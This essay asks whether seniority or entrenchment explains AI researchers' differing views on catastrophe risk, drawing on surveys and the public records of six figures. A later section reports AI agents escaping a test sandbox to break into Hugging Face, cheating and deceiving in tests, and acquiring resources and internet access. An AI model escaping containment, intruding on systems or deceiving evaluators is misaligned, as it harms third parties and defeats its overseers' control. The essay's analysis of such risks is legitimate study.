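Even if the difference between veterans and other researchers were real, it would explain very little of the disagreement, as with the age gaps in the studies of Darwin's reception and cliometrics. If veterans made up a tenth of the sample, veteran status would explain less than half of 1 per cent of the variance in whether respondents gave catastrophe at least a 5 per cent chance. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, and most of that disagreement is among people of the same seniority.

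Time in the field seems to matter more than age. People who started a PhD by 2003 had been in research for about 20 years, like the veterans, but were only 3 points below the average. Some of them must have moved into their current field later. If the difference between the two groups is not chance, it may come from the veterans' experience. They entered the field by 2003, when most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, and some had seen grand predictions about AI fail. They may also have had more invested in the belief that their work is beneficial. The survey can't distinguish between the first explanation, which would make their caution a reasonable use of experience, and the second, which would make it entrenchment.

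Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so the table leaves out any doubts about whether it will. Imagine two researchers who both think such machines would have a 10 per cent chance of being disastrous. One thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the machines will be built this century, and the other thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Their estimates of the chance of a disaster caused by machines built this century are then 9 per cent and 2 per cent, but their answers in the table would be the same. If senior researchers are sceptical mainly because they expect slow progress, their views of the risk differ from other researchers' views by more than the table shows.

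### Researchers who declined to answer

Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person on the list, so about 10 per cent of them responded. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar imbalance in a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences. Those who replied had lower h-indexes, a combined measure of output and citations, than those who didn't.

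A low response rate among senior researchers distorts the comparison only if those who didn't respond think differently from those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one senior researcher, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

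Grace discusses such refusals in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions, though she thinks the true figure is probably lower. Suppose 10 per cent is right for authors with more than 1,000 citations, and that all who stayed away for this reason would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 per cent. Of every 100 such authors, about 10 answered, 9 refused because of their opinions, and 81 were presumably busy or uninterested. If those 81 think like the 10 who answered, the share giving at least a 5 per cent chance falls from 59 per cent to about 54 per cent. The group would then be slightly less concerned than average instead of slightly more, but the survey would not have missed a large group of senior sceptics.

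People who work on AI safety may have been keener than others to answer, which would bias the results in the other direction. But only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, about 53 per cent of the other respondents would still have done so.

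### Familiarity with the arguments

Older researchers could be less concerned simply because they have spent less time on the arguments. If so, their age would matter less than what they had read, and a good summary might change their minds.

The 2023 survey provides some evidence against a strong effect of familiarity. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 per cent to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, the same as the median for all respondents. But people prefer round numbers, so two groups can have the same median even when their answers differ substantially. If 55 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of another answer 5 per cent or more, both medians will be exactly 5 per cent as long as fewer than half of each group go higher.

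Researchers may also have thought about the subject without knowing the arguments. Someone may have thought hard about unemployment but never encountered the claim that a capable system would try to avoid being switched off. AI Impacts avoided this problem in one question by showing some respondents a summary of the argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a system pursuing a goal that omits something people care about will often push the omitted thing to an extreme, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Of the 1,322 people who answered, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14 per cent said it was unimportant or not a real problem.

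Comparing veterans' and newcomers' answers to that question would be the fairest way to separate seniority from familiarity, since everyone had just read the same argument. If veterans were less concerned in general but rated Russell's argument as highly as newcomers did, lack of exposure could plausibly explain their lower concern. If they rejected the argument more often, something other than lack of exposure would have to explain it.

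Other differences between researchers seem to matter at least as much. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI to take about half as long as those who had studied in North America did. The form of the question had a similar effect. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability expected human-level AI much sooner than those asked to give a probability for a given year.

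### Surveys since 2023

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey of people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. The team invited 99,516 authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

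When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what one thing most worried them about AI, the most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan's team compared worries by gender, sector and three kinds of attitude, but not by age or career stage.

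Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could see the future and allows no other way of thinking about risk. Grace objects that the London survey had a much lower response rate and excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Both criticisms affect any comparison by seniority. When the response rate is low, more senior people with strong views may be missing, and Dietterich's refusal shows that a survey's wording can lead such people not to take part.

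AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake. Neither AI Impacts' announcement nor Portfolio's article breaks down the results by age or seniority.

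The median probability of extinction or severe loss of power rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. When most people answer either 5 or 10, a small shift in opinion can double the median. Changing the wording had an equally large effect in 2023, when a version of the question about humans failing to control advanced AI produced a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4. Answers to this version should have been lower than answers to the general one, because it describes only one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

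Other answers hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority went from 70 to 72 per cent, and the share who said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future went from 35 to 34 per cent.

The newest survey is too small to show whether senior researchers' views differ from those of their junior colleagues. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. If 20 of the 103 were veterans, the margin of error for that group could exceed 20 percentage points.

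### How much could newcomers have changed?

Newcomers can change a growing field's opinion even if nobody leaves, so it matters how many of them there are. If a field grows by a fraction g each year, the share of its members who have joined within the past n years is at least

1 − 1 / (1 + g)ⁿ.

If the field grows by 20 per cent a year, it is 4.3 times as large after eight years, and about 77 per cent of its members are new even if nobody has died or retired. If 5 per cent of the original members also leave each year, the figure rises to about 85 per cent.

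The surveys' mailing lists give a rough idea of how fast the field actually grew. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the list for the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, had 1,634 authors who published in 2015. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. If the two lists cover the same conferences, the field grew by about 17.5 per cent a year. *ARCHES* mentions only NeurIPS for the 2016 survey, and if that list left out ICML, the field grew more slowly. But Grace writes that AI Impacts invited authors from two venues before it expanded to six in 2023, so the lists probably match.

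Growth has not been steady, at least by this measure. The mailing lists for the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which cover the same six venues, were almost the same length. The lists also miss people who work in AI but don't publish at these venues.

If the field had kept growing at 17.5 per cent a year, at least 62 per cent of its members in 2022 would have joined since 2016. Yet Portfolio reports that the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2059 over that period. It then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people of every age could try. If newcomers had been bringing much shorter timelines with them, the date should have fallen steadily.

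Part of that fall may reflect who was on the list, because AI Impacts went from two venues to six in the same year. The next comparison used the same six venues, and the date moved another five years earlier, to 2042. If half the people on the list had changed, and if the date behaves roughly like an average, newcomers would have had to expect such machines about ten years sooner than the people they replaced for turnover alone to explain that shift.

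That much turnover in a year is possible, since each list covers a single year of publications and people who publish every other year drop in and out. But such people have no obvious reason to hold different opinions from one year to the next. A younger field would not explain much, either. Going by the 2023 figures, halving the share of veterans from 10 to 5 per cent would have raised the proportion giving at least 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome by only about half a point. Most of the recent change in timelines therefore probably came from researchers changing their minds.

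The surveys cannot confirm this, because they cover different people each time. They also stop reaching some researchers who are still in the field. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at these venues than they used to. A researcher who joins such a company and stops publishing drops off the mailing list, and the survey data can't distinguish them from someone who has retired.

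### Asking the same people again

Zhang and colleagues questioned some respondents from the 2016 survey again. They wrote to all 352, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. In 2016 these 49 people had given high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2062, and three years later they moved that date to 2076.

Over the same period, the field's overall forecast hardly changed. The 2016 respondents said 2058, and the 2018 authors said 2060, though for a slightly easier standard of human-level AI. At face value, researchers already in the field were moving towards later dates, while newcomers with earlier forecasts kept the overall figure steady. Two surveys of different people would not have revealed this. But 49 people are too few to rely on, and the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

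A larger panel is feasible. If AI Impacts could match the same proportion of its 2,778 respondents from 2023, it could compare the views of nearly 400 people before and after the rapid progress of the past three years. To measure replacement as well, it would need to trace people who had stopped publishing, including those now at AI companies, and survey newcomers separately. It could then check whether veterans had changed their estimates less than newcomers who started with the same estimate.

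The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a suitable project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports spring 2026 results for whole groups. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster expected the same odds by 2028. Superforecasters made up most of the sceptical side in the institute's 2023 debate on AI risk. The institute would have to compare each person's successive answers to find out how many forecasters have changed their minds and whether older ones did so less.

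## Do long-standing figures in the AI risk dispute fit the pattern?

Surveys of AI researchers seldom include the same people twice, but some participants in the dispute over AI catastrophe have stated their views publicly for many years. The six people in the table, three from each side, have all held their positions for about ten years or more. Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky show the clearest signs of entrenchment. Rodney Brooks and Stuart Russell have mostly defended their views in ways that others can check. Nick Bostrom has partly changed his views, and there is too little evidence to judge Andrew Ng.

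| Person | Side | Early public statement | Career stage at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Sceptic | 2015 | Mid-50s, head of AI research at Facebook |
| Rodney Brooks | Sceptic | 2014 | Late 50s, 38 years in AI, running a robot company |
| Andrew Ng | Sceptic | 2015 | Late 30s, chief scientist at Baidu |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Concerned | Early 2000s | Early 20s, founder of a small research institute |
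| Nick Bostrom | Concerned | 2002 | Late 20s, philosopher at the start of his career |
| Stuart Russell | Concerned | 2014 | Early 50s, co-author of the standard AI textbook |

Choosing people who have held a view for ten years creates a bias because it leaves out anyone who dropped theirs. The persistence of these six therefore does not show how often people in the dispute change their minds. Their records are more useful for seeing how they treated new evidence during that time.

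Both sides also have something to lose. Yudkowsky and Bostrom built their careers on warning about AI, while LeCun, Brooks and Ng have all run or worked for companies that develop AI or robots. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell rejects the charge that people warn of extinction to raise the value of their shares. He points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave such warnings before the company existed. Sceptics can use the same defence if they held their opinions before they started or joined their companies. Even if money did not cause an opinion, though, it may make that opinion harder to give up.

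### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning could recognise a picture of a cat but gave a machine no understanding of cats and no goals. A dangerous system would have to understand the world directly, have hands or other tools better than people's, and understand humans well enough to outwit them. He thought this would most likely take centuries, and that with spectacular luck AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

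In the same article, Brooks cited a review of 95 predictions about human-level AI. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and both groups tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which would make his own figure of centuries a guess too.

He has since risked his reputation more than most people in the dispute. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Most give a "no earlier than" year for an event, and some add a year by which it will have happened. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had hoped, for example, that by 2026 some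 laboratory would have shown a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house.

Brooks gives himself a mixed mark for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of work already published. ChatGPT and its rivals fit that description, since the key paper dates from 2017, but Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models. He also predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that could keep track of long-term context and did not fall into repetitive patterns. He scored this as too optimistic because language models still lack a lasting memory. A less strict judge might have said that language models met half the prediction and went well beyond it in other ways.

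In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, Brooks scored seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 major American cities before 2028. He made this test harder for himself by agreeing to count services whose remote staff can intervene, although he had originally meant cars with no human help. But he also uses a "hemming and hawing" category for cases where something seems to have arrived early but isn't quite what people had promised. This lets him decide afterwards whether a near miss counts against him.

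"No earlier than" predictions are also fairly easy to get right. If ten technologies each have a 15 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, a forecaster who writes "no earlier than 2028" beside all ten can expect to be right about eight or nine of them without knowing how they differ. Brooks deserves more credit than this suggests, because many people in 2018 thought his dates absurdly pessimistic. But a lower limit is little guide to when he expects something. In 2014 he thought lizard-like AI by 2044 would take spectacular luck, yet his 2018 list gives "no earlier than 2030" for an AI with the ongoing existence of a mouse.

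More importantly, none of the AI predictions on his list concerns catastrophe, or programming, mathematics or hacking, the abilities that now worry many people concerned about AI risk. His scores support his view that robots improve slowly in homes and on streets, but an AI system doesn't need a body to break into a computer. His 2014 article allowed for "other tools", so progress in software is relevant to one of the conditions he set for AI to be dangerous.

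Brooks would probably answer with the argument he made in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). When a person does something impressive, we can safely assume they have related abilities, and he thinks we wrongly assume the same of machines. That is a good reason to doubt that a system which writes excellent code also understands people. It is less reassuring about the coding ability itself, because a system can do damage with a narrow skill.

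Another possible test comes from Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), which argues that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid demonstrations in the laboratory. If dangerous AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, there should be at least a decade's warning. If the necessary ideas are already published, as they were for language models in 2018, much of that time may have passed.

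Brooks's record shows that he has kept his views on robots and defended them. We can't judge his view on catastrophe in the same way, because he has not scored that claim. He has moved a little from telling everyone to relax. In 2025 he predicted that language models would need a lot of machinery "to keep them boxed in", and that using them without controls would be annoying, dangerous or stupid, though he was thinking mainly of false answers, not a machine takeover.

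### LeCun and Ng

LeCun dismisses the danger for two main reasons, one about motives and one about ability. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. They reasoned that because AI did not evolve by competing to survive, it would have no such drive unless people built one in.

Russell replied in a public exchange on Facebook the same year that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off. LeCun answered that designers would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine open-ended goals without safeguards. His case therefore depended partly on a prediction that engineers wouldn't do this.

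His other reason is that language models lack any real grasp of the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the system became. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that writing a correct sentence about a table is not the same as understanding tables, and he may be right. But he chose the example because he thought text could not teach it, so the models' success should have made him somewhat less confident in his view.

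In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls many arguments of this kind. People said that AI might be dangerous if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing, scale the systems up a thousandfold and stop them from making things up. Companies then did the first two by ordinary means and made significant progress on the third. Anyone who had relied on those obstacles should now be more worried or have another reason for staying calm.

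LeCun does have a positive research programme. He left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs. If its systems overtake language models, he will have been right to hold out against most of the industry, much as he was about neural networks. This part of his record looks like defended persistence.

He has offered fewer such tests for his position on catastrophe. In 2024 he wrote that researchers would need the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than people. That is a condition of sorts, but he named no test that would show when a machine was smarter than a cat. The condition also creates an odd incentive, since by his own account someone like him is most likely to meet it.

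By October 2026 LeCun had grown more dismissive. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "completely deluded", and attributed the fears of some AI company staff to paranoia. Some of them may be anxious, but explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. LeCun has kept his conclusion even though one of his clearest predictions failed, and he has not said what result would worry him. These are signs of entrenchment but not proof, because his confidence may rest on knowledge of AI design that few people share.

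Ng is younger and has made fewer checkable claims. In 2015 he compared working on the danger of evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a real problem one day but is too far off to be worth anyone's effort now. Faster progress in AI since then should have weakened the comparison, but Ng gave no date, so nobody can say by how much.

In 2023 Andrew Ng asked to hear from people who thought AI could cause human extinction, and he discussed the subject with Geoffrey Hinton. Looking for the best opposing arguments is a sign of openness. Later that year he reported that he had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war and asked it to cut carbon emissions, but it did not use the command. This was a fair check on one system, but hardly anyone had predicted that GPT-4 would fail it. Ng's record contains too few tests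 of this kind, and too few dated statements, to show whether he is entrenched.

### Yudkowsky's record and its critics

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when he was about 20, to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had decided that intelligence does not guarantee this, and that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. In a series of essays in 2008, he called his earlier view a serious mistake. He was therefore able to change his mind in his early twenties, even though it meant rejecting the purpose for which he had founded his institute.

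Since then Yudkowsky has only become more certain. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, describes him as giving a virtually 100 per cent chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) will kill everyone. Garfinkel warns against relying heavily on these estimates, arguing that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risks is mixed at best and that he tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. In his youth Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would soon cause human extinction. He also predicted that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010.

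Both forecasts failed, but they are better evidence of overconfidence than of entrenchment. Yudkowsky made them when he was very young, partly to support a view he later gave up, and an entrenched person would have stood by the forecasts. His admirers should worry instead that he was extremely confident both before and after he changed his mind.

Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that a single small project might quickly leap far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected many projects to improve gradually as they accumulated specialised knowledge. One commenter replied that Hanson had done much worse in that debate, and that both men deserved a lot of credit for seeing so early that AI would matter. Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. General learning methods have gone further than Hanson expected,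 but they have needed huge sums of money and several competing companies rather than a small team with a brilliant idea.

Other commenters agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but disagreed with Garfinkel about how to respond. Garfinkel preferred to give more weight to cautious researchers with better-calibrated forecasts, while some of his critics wanted to correct for the overconfidence and then take Yudkowsky's picture of the world seriously. These positions are compatible if, as another commenter suggested, thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly, but he stood by several of his other points.

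Yudkowsky has done better on at least one forecast with a deadline. In early 2022, he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress, recorded their probabilities that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent and Christiano 8. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by two to one, which is weak evidence.

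A more serious charge is that Yudkowsky's arguments for doom predate deep learning. In the 2000s he wrote mostly about hand-designed programs that would then rewrite themselves, whereas today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once stressed how hard it would be to put human values into a form a machine could use. GPT-4 can judge everyday moral situations about as sensibly as most people, so Barnett thought this part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected.

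Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. They have some evidence for this, since one of them, Rob Bensinger, published an essay called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in 2013. So they did not invent the distinction to escape an awkward result. But the distinction makes their position harder to test, because an AI that behaves well might care about people or might only understand what they want to see.

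Reviewers renewed the charge after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute's successor, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that their case still relied on the old idea of a sudden leap in ability. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Defenders of the book answered that its argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. They said that AI will at some point become strong enough to kill everyone, and methods that worked before that point will have to work the first time after it.

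The book does engage with modern AI, arguing that deep learning makes the problem worse because companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody knows what goals a system has picked up in training. Yudkowsky has kept the conclusion and replaced some of the reasons. That can be legitimate, since a true conclusion may have more than one argument for it. But his confidence did not visibly fall when the world turned out quite differently from the one he had pictured. If he held the conclusion because of the original arguments, he should have lost some confidence, at least until the new arguments had held up to scrutiny.

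It is also unclear what would lower it. The book's claim concerns superhuman AI built with anything like present methods, so good behaviour by today's systems cannot refute it. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation. He calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. LeCun's house cat comparison has the same problem, because he can say that no real intelligence exists yet, whatever today's systems do.

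### Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom argued in a 1998 article that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of this century. That forecast is still open until 2033, and it looks much less eccentric now than it did then. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might die out, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide audience. Like Yudkowsky's early work, the book was mostly about machines that pursue explicit goals, and it contained little about systems trained on human writing.

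His concern has since shifted towards the other danger, that fear might stop people from ever building advanced AI. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, in this case ordinary ageing. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,000 years while a failed one would kill her at once. On life expectancy alone, she should accept any risk of failure below 96 per cent, because at 96 per cent she could still expect 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 years on average.

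In this calculation, Bostrom assumes that the risk is large and asks whether people alive today should take it anyway, so the result does not mean that he now thinks the risk is small. He also sets aside future generations, whose interests had been central to much of his earlier work, and a reader who cares about them will reject the result. Still, he published an argument that many of his old allies would dislike, which he probably would not have done if he were mainly protecting the reputation he gained from *Superintelligence*.

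Russell was a central figure in AI when he reached his position. In the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded, but he began to warn the public only around 2014. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, the interviewer asked whether he regretted not having built safety into the textbook by about 2010. He answered that it could have been there by 1994, which admits a mistake but also makes his present view look better.

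Russell's argument has changed little. A machine may sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, so he wants designers to build machines that are never quite certain what people want. Engineers can try this proposal, as they can LeCun's plan for a different kind of AI, but Russell's has not yet shaped the leading systems. If companies made today's kind of AI reliably safe without it, his diagnosis would look much weaker.

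Russell also says what would satisfy him. In his interview with NDTV, he compared Amodei's proposal to slow down AI development to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants companies to be allowed to proceed only if they show that their systems have the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers must. That demand commits him to accepting some possible demonstration of safety. It is not quite the same as saying what would change his mind about the risk, though, and a regulator could set the standard so high that nobody ever met it.

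Russell has made few dated forecasts, so his record is hard to score. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports Russell's examples of a large but survivable AI disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid or freezes its financial system for weeks, but Russell attached no year to any of them. The defense of his persistence is a clear argument and a testable remedy, not a list of successful predictions.

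### How each side read the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People on both sides of the dispute commented on the incident over the next few months, so it is useful to compare their reactions, although those who commented later had fuller reports.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes meant to contain them, which he called leaky and horribly designed, and said such incidents were "totally preventable". Another veteran, the machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan, was equally unmoved. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) reports that he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and the summer's debate "totally frustrating". Jordan had been saying similar things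 since at least 2019.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, called the break-in a wake-up call in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. He pointed out that agents had already been willing to cheat and deceive in controlled tests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Russell was more restrained about what agents had managed so far, telling ERR Novaator that they had stolen information as naively as children robbing a bank. But he said it was only a matter of time before they learned to cover their tracks.

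Part of this disagreement is about words. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the physicist Max Tegmark spoke of AI systems with their own goals. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, denied that the agents had formed any goal or motive, and thought they were "just trying to cheat on a test". Both descriptions can fit the same behaviour, since somebody else set the task and the agents chose a harmful way to do it.

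That is the situation in Russell's story about the coffee robot, so LeCun's remark that the agents did as they were told describes the kind of failure Russell had warned about and doesn't answer him. LeCun's complaint about the sandboxes also fits poorly with his own 2019 argument, which relied on designers not being stupid enough to leave out safeguards. He now says that one of the world's leading AI companies designed its safeguards horribly. He can keep his view of machines, but he has given up part of his view of engineers, and the case for fearing catastrophe requires only one careless company.

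The event also supports Yudkowsky less than it may seem to. The agents misbehaved in public and were weak enough to be caught, nobody died, and developers and governments had a chance to respond. Critics of his book had predicted that gradual progress would bring failures like these. His claim that everything depends on a single attempt becomes less convincing if people learn from them, though if they don't, he can fairly say that the warning made no difference.

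Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, argued that deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence about the developer's precautions, not about a will emerging in the software. Her argument does not depend on either forecast. On her reading, the remedy would include testing requirements and legal liability as well as more research on how to give AI the right goals. Her point about responsibility is sound, but a company can be at fault for failing to contain something dangerous, so blaming the company does not show that the AI was safe.

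Gary Marcus, who wrote the account of the agents cheating on a test, is a well-known critic of language models. His reaction does not fit neatly into either camp, since someone can doubt that language models are intelligent and still think they are dangerous. He noted that OpenAI had switched off guardrails that might have prevented the attack in ordinary use, but he still called the event a wake-up call and argued for slowing down or pausing.

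A fair-minded person should have changed their estimate of the risk only a little. Suppose companies are careless enough that an incident like this had a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2026 even if AI will never threaten humanity's survival, and a 90 per cent chance if it will. The incident then multiplies the odds of such a threat by 1.8. Someone who had put the risk at 0.1 per cent should go to about 0.2, someone at 25 per cent should go to about 38, and someone at 99 per cent should stay close to 99. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates are so close to 0 and 100 per cent that their small reactions are not evidence for or against bias.

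The break-in also does not clearly meet the condition that sceptics accepted in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, which was that evaluators find AI able to replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It is evidence for at most some of these abilities.

LeCun's phrase "totally preventable" could be the basis for a better test. If companies build sandboxes that independent experts approve in advance, and agents keep escaping as they become more capable, he will have been wrong. If the escapes stop, people worried about AI risk will have lost one of their best examples. The approval has to come first, because otherwise any escape could be blamed on a badly built sandbox.

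### People who changed sides

The rule of ten years leaves out the people who changed their minds, who matter most to Planck's claim. Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the danger of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had also come to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. Bengio had also expected human-level AI to be decades away, but changed his mind at 59, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Both men changed their minds late in their careers, even though their new views could harm the technology that had made them famous. LeCun, who is between them in age and has a similar background, saw the same systems and did not change his mind.

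Hinton and Bengio had been more relaxed about AI catastrophe than opposed to people who feared it, so they are not quite the opponents Planck had in mind. Holden Karnofsky is a closer match. In 2012, as the co-founder of a charity evaluator, he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and its arguments. He suggested that people could build AI as a tool that gives answers rather than an agent that acts. By 2016 he had publicly explained why his view had changed, and Open Philanthropy, which he helped to found, had made AI risk a priority. He was in his thirties and took about four years to change his mind. He spent much of that time talking to people who were already worried, so both their arguments and their company may have influenced him.

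Shifts in the other direction have been smaller among these figures. The clearest example is Bostrom, who still thinks the risk is real.

Democracy Now! reported that over 1,100 scientists and senior employees at leading AI companies had called for tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers at such companies had signed a letter, apparently the same one, warning of enormous risk to humanity. The passage quoted in the broadcast is milder: society "may need the option to buy time". Nobody recorded what the signatories thought five years earlier, so we can't tell how many had changed their minds and how many were already worried when they joined these companies.

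## How far does the analogy with past scientific disputes hold?

People who argue about AI catastrophe seldom quote Planck, and the best-known uses of the funeral saying in AI concern methods rather than whether AI might kill people. Hinton repeated it in 2017, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, while encouraging students to doubt backpropagation. Gary Marcus used Hinton's words as an epigraph in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which argues that deep learning needs to be supplemented with other techniques.

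An undated web essay, You On AI's *Max Planck*, comes closer. It predicts that conversational machines will be accepted as students who grew up with them replace people who did not. It also proposes giving more credence on AI to researchers who expected modest results and were then unsettled by what they built ("Reluctance is a credential"). That rule favours converts such as Hinton over people who have argued for one side all along.

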